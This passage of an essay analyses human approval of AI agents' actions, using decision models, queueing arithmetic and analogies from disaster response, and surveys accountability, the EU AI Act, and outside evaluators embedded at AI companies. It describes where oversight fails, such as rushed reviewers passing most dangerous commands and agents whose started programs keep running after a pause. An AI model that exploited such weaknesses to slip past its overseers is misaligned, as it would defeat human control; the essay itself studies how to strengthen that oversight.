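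The mayor called for voluntary evacuation the next morning and made it mandatory only for residents outside the levees. The Atlantic's *We're Hitting the Limits of Hurricane Preparedness* (2021) estimates that officials have perhaps 60 hours of usable warning, because an evacuation has to be nearly complete when tropical-storm winds arrive. The city's report recommends that the city work out with the state when it becomes "too late" to reverse the lanes.

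Evacuating too readily is also dangerous. Nearly 100 people died in the evacuation of Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005, largely because of gridlock and extreme heat. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) used a model of storm movement to calculate how many false alarms officials should expect. With typical clearance times, officials who want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary. In some places the figure is above 90%.

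The deadline depends partly on the storm and partly on choices about roads. Louisiana's 72 hours include 22 for preparing the highways, although crews did that work in six hours before Hurricane Katrina. Florida instead opens road shoulders to traffic, which takes two to four hours. Regnier estimated that cutting the time officials need from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because they could decide later with a better forecast. Similarly, a quick way to stop or reverse an AI agent's action is valuable because it lets an overseer learn more before committing.

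### Approve, refuse or wait

The simplest model of an evacuation offers two choices, to protect people or not. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replace it with "protect or wait", a choice that the manager faces again every six hours. If protection costs *C*, an unprotected strike costs *L* and the chance of a strike is *p*, the manager should protect when

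*C* < *pL* − *V*,

where *V* is the value of waiting. Finding *V* means working backwards from the last possible decision, since protection costs more the later it begins.

The same forecast can justify opposite decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that protection costs 1, an unprotected strike costs 100, and the chance of a strike is 5%, so *pL* is 5. The next reading will settle whether the danger is real. On the tsunami coast, waiting ten minutes for that reading leaves time to prevent only half the loss. The expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × (1 + 50) = 2.55, which makes *V* equal to 2.45. Protecting now costs only 1, so the operator should warn now. For the hurricane, suppose that waiting six hours leaves time to prevent all but 5 of the 100. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.05 × (1 + 5) = 0.30, which is less than 1, so the manager should wait.

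For an AI agent's request, waiting works the other way round. It holds back the action that might do harm, and what the overseer loses is some of the action's benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *U* the harm if it is, *B* the benefit if it isn't, and *D* the cost of delaying the decision to make a check. If the check will settle the matter, the three answers have these expected values:

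- Approve now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pU*
- Refuse: 0
- Wait and check: (1 − *p*)*B* − *D*

The overseer should therefore wait if *D* is smaller than both *pU* and (1 − *p*)*B*. Otherwise, the overseer should approve when (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pU* and refuse when it is smaller. This comparison gives the same threshold for refusal as before, because the loss from a wrongful refusal is the benefit forgone.

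If *B* = 1, *U* = 99 and the command to delete the branches has a 2% chance of being a mistake, approving it has an expected value of −1 and refusing it has an expected value of 0. If the delay from asking the colleague who last used the branches reduces the value by 0.1, waiting for the answer has an expected value of 0.88 and is the best option. If the command deletes scratch files instead, with *U* = 1, approving it at once has an expected value of 0.96, so the check isn't worth making.

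Real checks miss some harmful actions. If a check catches only a share *s* of them and never objects to a harmless action, waiting for it is better than approving immediately only when *D* is less than *spU*. If an engineer leaves the request on the screen during lunch and learns nothing, *s* is zero and the delay is a pure loss. An approval aid could help most here by naming a check, how long it will take, and what it could reveal. The Indonesian timeline does this when it shows the next buoy.

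Nobody will calculate these numbers for each request, and *p* is usually a guess. But a company could set rough values of *U*, *B* and *D* for common kinds of action, because the rule depends mainly on which of them is much larger than the others.

### When pausing does harm

The rule must handle urgent requests. Suppose an AI agent guarding a company's network sees what looks like an intruder copying customer records. It asks to disconnect the server, which would also take the shop offline. The default outcome here is the same as for the tsunami, because the harm continues while the request waits for an answer.

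Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 30%, a needless disconnection does 10 units of harm, and stopping a real theft brings 50 units of benefit, which a twenty-minute investigation would halve. Approving the disconnection at once has an expected benefit of 0.7 × 50 = 35 and an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Investigating first would lose an expected 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 units of benefit, far more than the harm it could prevent, so the overseer should approve without investigating.

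Suppose the agent asks to wipe the server instead, and the harm of doing so needlessly is 200. The expected harm from approving rises to 60, while the expected harm from delay is still 17.5. Waiting is now best, with an expected value of 17.5 compared with −25 for approving and 0 for refusing. So although an attack makes delay more harmful for both actions, the overseer should still check before approving the wipe. The overseer should approve unplugging the server without checking first, because unplugging is easy to reverse.

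Even a well-designed prompt won't help if the request arrives when everyone is asleep. The company would do better to authorize the agent in advance to disconnect a server by itself when it detects copying on that scale. A person would then have to review the decision and reconnect the server if it was wrong. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a similar exception to a compulsory waiting period for new AI models. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of one named version of a model, only to respond to one specific incident, and an official body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

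Such exceptions need narrow limits because attackers can exploit them. An attacker who learns that suspicious copying disconnects the server could fake some copying to take the shop offline. Strict rules about evidence, by contrast, can block a response that is needed. The gate that Hossain and colleagues tested blocks an action when the record is incomplete. That is sensible for sending invoices, but intruders often delete logs, so the record may be least complete when the defender most needs to act.

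Pausing an agent can also do harm even without an attacker. An agent moving customer accounts between two databases might ask for permission halfway through, when each database holds half the accounts and neither works properly. It should ask before it starts, or at a point where everything still works if the answer takes an hour. Pausing an agent also doesn't necessarily stop programs it has already started, so the approval aid should show what will keep running.

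These cases are exceptions to the idea that an AI agent can always wait. In each, either something outside the agent is getting worse or the agent has left a job unfinished, and software may be able to recognise this. Neither is true of most requests to edit a file or send a report.

### A queue of requests

If no hazard imposes a deadline, why do overseers feel hurried? One reason is the number of requests. Suppose that one person reviews requests from many agents and uses the consent ledger, with which volunteers took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision. Treating this as the average, the reviewer can handle 3,600 / 33.2, or about 108 requests an hour. Let μ be that capacity and λ the average number of requests that arrive each hour. If requests arrive at random, and decision times vary randomly with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), the average wait before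 the reviewer turns to a request is

*T* = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

At 90 requests an hour, the average wait is about 2.7 minutes. At 105 it is about 17 minutes, so a 17% increase in requests makes the wait six times as long. At the higher rate, the reviewer is busy 97% of the time and has almost no slack to catch up after a burst. About 30 requests are waiting on average, and each probably keeps an agent idle. Someone with four agents will never see a queue this long, because an agent waiting for an answer usually can't ask for anything else.

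The plain prompt in the same study took 16.3 seconds, which roughly doubles the reviewer's capacity. But the plain prompt also more than doubles the share of harmful requests that people approve. The table below compares four arrangements at 105 requests an hour, assuming that one request in 1,000 is harmful (about four in a 40-hour week) and that the software in the last row clears only harmless requests.

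| Arrangement | Average wait | Harmful requests approved per week |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the ledger | 17 min | 1.0 |
| One reviewer with the plain prompt | 15 s | 2.3 |
| Two reviewers with the ledger, sharing a queue | 10 s | 1.0 |
| One reviewer with the ledger, after software clears 90% of requests | 4 s | 1.0 |

A manager with a queue of 30 idle agents can shorten the wait by simplifying the approval prompt, but this leads to more unsafe approvals. Adding a second reviewer shortens the wait slightly more without that increase. Companies prefer software that clears the easy requests because a second reviewer adds a salary.

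The numbers are optimistic in two ways. The study reported median times, and a few very slow decisions usually pull the average above the median. If the average were 40 seconds, the reviewer could handle only 90 requests an hour, and the queue would keep growing. The error rates would also probably be higher for a reviewer who rarely sees a harmful request.

Filtering also gives people more time for the decisions that remain. In the snapshot from inside OpenAI, answering all 720 requests by hand would take 6.6 hours at the ledger's speed. Someone who saw only the three left after automated review could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour. Ten minutes is enough time to ask a colleague or test the command on a copy.

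The order of the queue matters too. Friedemann and colleagues were working on a display that would show the operator the most relevant incidents first, such as those with the highest magnitude and the least time left for a decision. A queue of agent requests could likewise put a request to disconnect a server ahead of fifty requests to edit files. Serving requests in order of arrival would make the urgent one wait 17 minutes on average.

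### Advice for people in a hurry

Whether advice helps hurried people depends partly on how much reading it adds. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues found the ledger nearly as tiring as the full log. On a standard questionnaire, they rated their workload at an average of 43.0 with the ledger, 44.3 with the log and 27.3 with the plain prompt. Volunteers with the ledger answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 57.1% with the plain prompt. They evidently used the extra time to understand what they were approving, and a reviewer who rushes would lose some of that benefit.

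Small changes in presentation can save a little time. Friedemann and colleagues cite work by Endsley and Kiris in which people decided slightly faster when a system showed its confidence as high, medium or low than when it showed a percentage or a continuous bar. The Indonesian screen uses a bar divided into blocks for this reason. But speed isn't the only thing that matters, and the Swedish dispatchers made little use of a similar confidence signal.

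Both ambulance trials tested advice on people doing urgent work, but neither they nor the ledger study varied how much time participants had. None of the three can therefore separate the effect of hurry from the effect of the advice. A direct test for approvals would give two groups the same requests and display, but show only one group a growing queue of idle agents. If that group approved more harmful requests, the company would know that hiding the queue is a simple way to reduce such approvals.

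In a study by Faas and colleagues, people overseeing an AI grader came to prefer looking for its typical mistakes over checking every answer. Hurried overseers might do the same, so it may help to tell them which errors to look for. With agents, though, an employer can often remove the deadline instead.

### A deadline set by policy

Companies also rush decisions about whole models, although they make them only a few times a year. The pressure comes from rivals and investors, so a law or a public promise could in principle relieve it by requiring a minimum delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed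 limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

The limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that this postponement let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 issues. A delay is worth having if people use it for work like this. The rule for single actions must also apply here, so waiting is worthwhile only if a check might change the decision.

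Several critics consider Anthropic's 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14 days amount to slowing to about 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea of a waiting period but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model,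 which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Both estimates come from forecasting models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland also stresses that the figures are very uncertain. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the result is disappointing by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock point out that the September essay said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

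When the wait starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A company that chose its own starting date could begin counting before the model was finished. In annawang's version, the count starts when the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, and the company may use that model only for safety testing until the wait ends. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) explains that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel would start the count at public release. Patel reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't dare to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. Starting the count at release would also let outsiders look for problems during the wait, but it would give companies a reason to release dangerous models sooner.

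What happens at the end of the wait is at least as important. Under Anthropic's commitment, the company may use the model for research on day 15 unless it decides otherwise, so the default is approval. An agent's request, by contrast, normally stays blocked until somebody approves it. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. An agency with that power could use the waiting period to decide whether to block a model, provided its staff could reach a conclusion in 60 days. Lifland supports the power but expects its judgements to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

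Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about *D*, the loss from delay, and about how much safety research could achieve in that time. A company that waits alone may lose customers and investors to a rival, and a country that waits alone may lose its lead. If everyone waits, each loses much less relative to the others. AI companies could give themselves more time by agreeing to wait, whereas New Orleans and Houston could not slow a storm by agreeing to take longer over their decisions.

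## Accountability

After a company has waited its 60 days, somebody still has to decide whether to use the new model, just as the engineer has to answer the prompt after asking a colleague. If the decision turns out badly, people will want to know who is accountable. They may mean any of four things:

- Authority is the power to decide. The engineer has it if the command can't run without their approval.
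- A duty to explain is an obligation to tell somebody what one decided and why.
- Legal liability means having to pay damages or face punishment.
- Blame is what colleagues, newspapers and the person's own conscience assign, whether or not a court agrees.

Investigating why a decision went wrong can be completely separate from holding individuals responsible for it, as it was after the Fukushima accident. The government committee that asked why nobody had used the SPEEDI forecasts said from the start that it would not pursue anyone's personal responsibility. Prosecutors twice declined to charge former executives of the plant's owner, but a citizens' panel forced the indictment of three of them. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted them, and the judges acquitted all three. In a separate shareholder suit, a court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, but a higher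 court overturned the order in 2025.

### A named commander

Rasmussen and colleagues describe Danish rules, as they stood in 1986, that established in advance who had authority in an emergency. The Fire Services Act gave command at a fire to the chief fire officer or a representative, and a ministry instruction extended this to explosions, chemical spills, collapsed buildings, train crashes and several other accidents. In very large accidents, the head of police coordinated all the emergency operations.

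Other people often knew more than the commander. For chemical accidents, fire brigades could phone a group of four chemists at night, who aimed to give the most urgent advice within ten minutes. In the 151 calls on which one of the chemists kept statistics, 53% of callers had a chemical name that the chemist understood at once, and about 7% had a trade name that nobody could translate. Official guidance listed many other possible advisers, including hospitals, road authorities and poison experts, but it left the command structure and the authority to decide unchanged.

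A 1978 fire at a wood-preservative factory in Kolding shows why somebody had to hold that authority. Putting the fire out quickly would wash chemicals into the sewers and perhaps a lake or inlet, while letting it burn would send poisonous smoke over the area. A chemist could describe both kinds of pollution but had no special standing to choose between them. Advice could also be wrong. When gas escaped from a railway tank car in Nørresundby in 1980, the gas company's staff misinformed the firefighters, who first tried to shut off the wrong car. More than 13,000 kg of gas escaped before they finished, luckily without serious consequences.

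The chief fire officer also inspected hotels, factories and warehouses, and had to prepare plans for the riskiest ones. The office accountable for a fire could therefore try to prevent it or prepare for it. An engineer who answers an agent's approval requests usually has no such power over the agent's training, its default settings or the number of requests.

*Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems* holds that when authority moves down to the people acting, status reports and accountability data have to flow up and sideways. The US Office of Emergency Preparedness could take command of any federal resource in a declared emergency, but in Turoff's experience there, authority "flows down to where the action occurs". In EMISARI, his system for the agency, every entry showed who contributed it and when, and contributors could describe its quality with adjectives from a shared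 list. An official reading a figure for fuel reserves could see who had reported it and whether that person considered it a guess.

Approval prompts delegate authority to the engineer at the desk. Managers receive some information about approvals if the employer has switched on logging, but colleagues receive very little. A colleague who planned to finish one of the branches next week is the person best placed to object, but will probably learn of the approval only after the branch is gone.

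### Reasons on file

American wildfire managers keep a fuller record. When a fire on federal land escapes the first crews, the agency administrator (a forest supervisor, for example) must choose a strategy and delegate its execution to an incident commander. The administrator does this in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System, which Noonan-Wright, Opperman and colleagues describe in *Developing the US Wildland Fire Decision Support System* (2011). The system shows the administrator maps, the buildings and other values at risk, and forecasts of the fire's spread. One of its models simulates the fire under many possible weather sequences and maps the chance that it will reach each place.

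The administrator then publishes a decision, which contains the objectives, the chosen course of action, its estimated cost and the reasons for choosing it. As the fire develops, the administrator must periodically reassess whether the decision still holds. If it doesn't, a new decision replaces it and the old one stays on file.

Such a file is useful largely because it is dated. Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it ends badly. An inquiry that has the forecast and the reasons recorded on the second day of a fire can at least try to judge the decision by what the administrator knew then. But the software does not ensure that the written reasons are the real ones. An official who expects an inquiry may write with it in mind, and can easily paste in text from the last fire.

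It is worth spending an hour writing up the strategy for a fire that burns for weeks, but not a request to delete branches. For an AI agent, the practical equivalent is probably one statement of reasons per task. An engineer might write "remove branches merged before June, private copies only" when starting the agent, and every later approval would refer to that statement. The engineer would reassess it when the agent proposed something it doesn't cover.

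### Advisers on trial

The maker of an approval aid gives advice but does not make the decision, which raises the question of what advisers owe when their advice does harm. Italian courts spent several years on such a case.

In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes frightened residents of L'Aquila. On 31 March, Italy's civil protection department brought members of its Major Risks Commission to the city for a meeting. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview before the meeting that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were discharging energy. Seismologists reject that reasoning. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

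Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although reports abroad often described the case as a trial for failing to predict it. They argued that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and that the reassurance had changed people's behaviour. Relatives testified that families who had always gone outside after a tremor stayed in bed that night. In October 2012 the judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

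An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both results a year later. The appeal judges assessed the experts by the science of the time and found no crime, but they held De Bernardinis, the official, responsible for telling the public something the science did not support.

I think that distinction is sensible, and it applies to the wording of approval aids. An aid that reports "no sensitive files found in the 40 files checked" has given an assessment. A green tick or the word "safe" is closer to the television interview, because it encourages people to drop a precaution they would otherwise have taken. The prosecution's test for causation also applies, and here it means establishing whether the overseer would have checked the branches if the aid had shown nothing.

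Punishing advisers has a cost, though, which a small calculation brings out. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *J* the adviser's personal loss from a false reassurance, and *F* the personal loss from a false alarm. An adviser who looks after themselves will raise the alarm whenever

*p* > *F* / (*J* + *F*).

If a missed danger harms the public 100 times as much as a false alarm, the public would want an alarm whenever *p* is above about 1%. An adviser who risks prison for a miss and mild embarrassment for a false alarm might put *J* at 10,000 times *F*, and would raise the alarm whenever *p* is above about 0.01%. Nearly all of those alarms would be false, and people would learn to ignore them. A company that pays for every miss by its approval aid, and for nothing else, has the same reason to flag almost everything. If it instead pays for no misses and loses customers when its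 prompts annoy them, it has a reason to flag almost nothing.

### Who answers for an approved action

Four parties have a hand in the deletion of the branches.

| | What they decide | What they alone can explain |
|---|---|---|
| User who clicks | Whether this action runs | What "old branches" meant |
| Employer | Which agent to use, its permissions, the workload | Why one person had 100 requests an hour |
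| Agent's maker | How the agent behaves, and its default mode | Why the model proposed the deletion |
| Approval aid's maker | What the screen shows and leaves out | Why the aid raised no warning |

The same company often makes both the AI agent and the tool that reviews its actions, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their coding agents. The two models may share errors, and the company has a conflict of interest because every warning is also a criticism of its own product. Automatic review also shifts authority to the company, since users who leave it on let the company's model decide most cases. Danish commanders never gave their chemists that authority.

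The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the provider of an AI system and the organisation using it, but only when the Act classes the use as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sets priorities for sending ambulances, so the Act probably covers tools like those in the Swedish and Danish trials, but the list does not include general coding agents.

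These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

The Act regulates oversight but doesn't settle who pays if something goes wrong. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for destroyed data, but not for data used for professional purposes, so the team that lost its branches would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

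No general US law requires human oversight of AI agents, but a 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires it of federal agencies for "high-impact" uses. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows other defences, including the argument that another person was at fault, so a company can still argue that the user who approved the agent's action is to blame.

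### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

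One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the operators had acted on their instrument readings. Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so.

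The conditions Elish describes fit approval prompts well. The overseer comes in at the end of a process that a machine has run, sees what somebody else chose to display, and has their name attached to the result. In the invoice case, the log would accurately record that the user had approved sending report.csv to the auditor, but it would omit nearly everything that mattered.

Sometimes, though, the operator did have control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and had no proper way of dealing with drivers' growing complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.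 Elish's critics can fairly reply that the driver was neglecting the only task assigned, but the company had taken a second employee out of the car and had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

People do not always blame the human, however. Awad, Levine and colleagues showed participants descriptions of crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The crumple zone therefore seems to form mainly where the human has also made a mistake, and an unsafe approval always looks like a mistake by the person who gave it.

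Overseers should still be held accountable to some degree, because they have less reason to read a request if nobody will ever ask about the approval.

### Whether accountability makes people careful

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that intuition with students doing a simulated flight task. The students kept a moving target in position while watching a set of gauges, and a computer aid alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers' earlier paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had found that people with such an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3% of the same events.

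*Accountability and automation bias* (2000) describes an experiment in which some students were told that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Some had to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response or their tracking of the target. The remaining students were not accountable for anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. Accountability for speed or tracking had no such benefit.

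This result should worry employers who count how many requests each reviewer clears. Their reviewers are accountable, but for speed.

Professionals may respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to have it. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) suggests that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before they decide, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. The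 second condition isn't met when an engineer knows that the boss wants the release out on Friday.

A later experiment complicates the advice to ask about the process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew with time, but the latter group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Unlike forecasters, overseers mostly don't find out whether they were right, so accountability for results would teach them little, and a few would be punished for bad luck.

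None of these experiments involved approving an AI agent's actions. An employer could test the idea with little effort by telling half of its reviewers that someone will ask them to explain a few of their approvals each week, and comparing how many planted commands each half refuses. The questions would rarely uncover harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a supervisor asks about 1% of requests, an engineer who reviews 100 requests a day would be asked about a harmful one roughly every four years. Any benefit would have to come from reviewers expecting to be asked, or from asking mostly about irreversible actions.

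### Outsiders in the building

Employers can make their engineers explain themselves, but AI companies have had to answer to hardly anyone. In autumn 2026, two of them let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

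The terms differ, and three of the arrangements show how.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed areas, six people for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive, non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
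| Further limits | Anthropic has no veto | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three assessors are allowed to tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and that Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

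METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

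Readers still learned things that Anthropic had not told them. Its public risk report in August had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the company exceeded that factor overall, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who could read both versions was able to correct the impression that the public one gave, though the public has to take the correction largely on trust.

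*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, which METR discloses, and to Anthropic's ability to withdraw whatever authority METR has. The supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, act under laws that the banks can't cancel. Japan's parliamentary commission on Fukushima could legally demand documents from the government and the plant's owner, while METR can ask Anthropic for documents and tell the public if it refuses.

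OpenAI's critics complain mostly about how much access its assessors get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

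In all these arrangements, the company keeps the authority to decide. The assessors take over part of its duty to explain, which is useful, but their findings don't make anyone liable.

### What an approval record should contain

Suppose the branches are gone and somebody has to judge the engineer. A log entry reading "approved, 14:02" is almost useless for this. A fair inquiry would need:

- the request and the screen exactly as the engineer saw them, including what lay behind a further click
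- the aid's advice, its stated confidence and its version
- the engineer's original instructions and restrictions
- the answers the prompt offered, how long the engineer took, and how many other requests were waiting
- for actions that nobody can undo, a sentence of reasons
- what the action did, and whether anyone repaired it

Software can record all of this automatically except the reasons. The record should include the number of waiting requests because an eight-second reading time looks like negligence to anyone who doesn't know that thirty idle agents were waiting.

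Investigators also need to know how other reviewers perform with the same screen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of reviewers are careless, and that careless reviewers approve 90% of harmful requests while careful ones approve 25%. One unsafe approval then raises the chance that the reviewer is careless from 20% to 47%. If the screen is so poor that careful reviewers approve 80% of harmful requests and careless ones 95%, the chance rises only to 23%, and the approval is mainly evidence against the screen. Anthropic's hired testers let through about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the second case is plausible. A company can estimate these rates with planted tests, and one that has never run any has weak grounds for blaming its staff.

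Such a record may not protect the public if the employer and the vendor keep the only copies. They could produce the entry showing that a human approved the action and withhold the test results showing that most people would have approved it too. A copy that neither can alter, and that an outside investigator can read, would protect the engineer as well as the people harmed. It would also record someone's working day in intimate detail, so it should be opened only after an incident, and employers shouldn't use it to rank their staff.

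The way aviation and other transport investigations are kept separate from liability is also worth copying. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the Board can look for causes while courts deal with liability. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The duty covers only the gravest incidents, so users could approve thousands of actions that lose code branches or leak invoices, and no one outside the companies would be able to count them.
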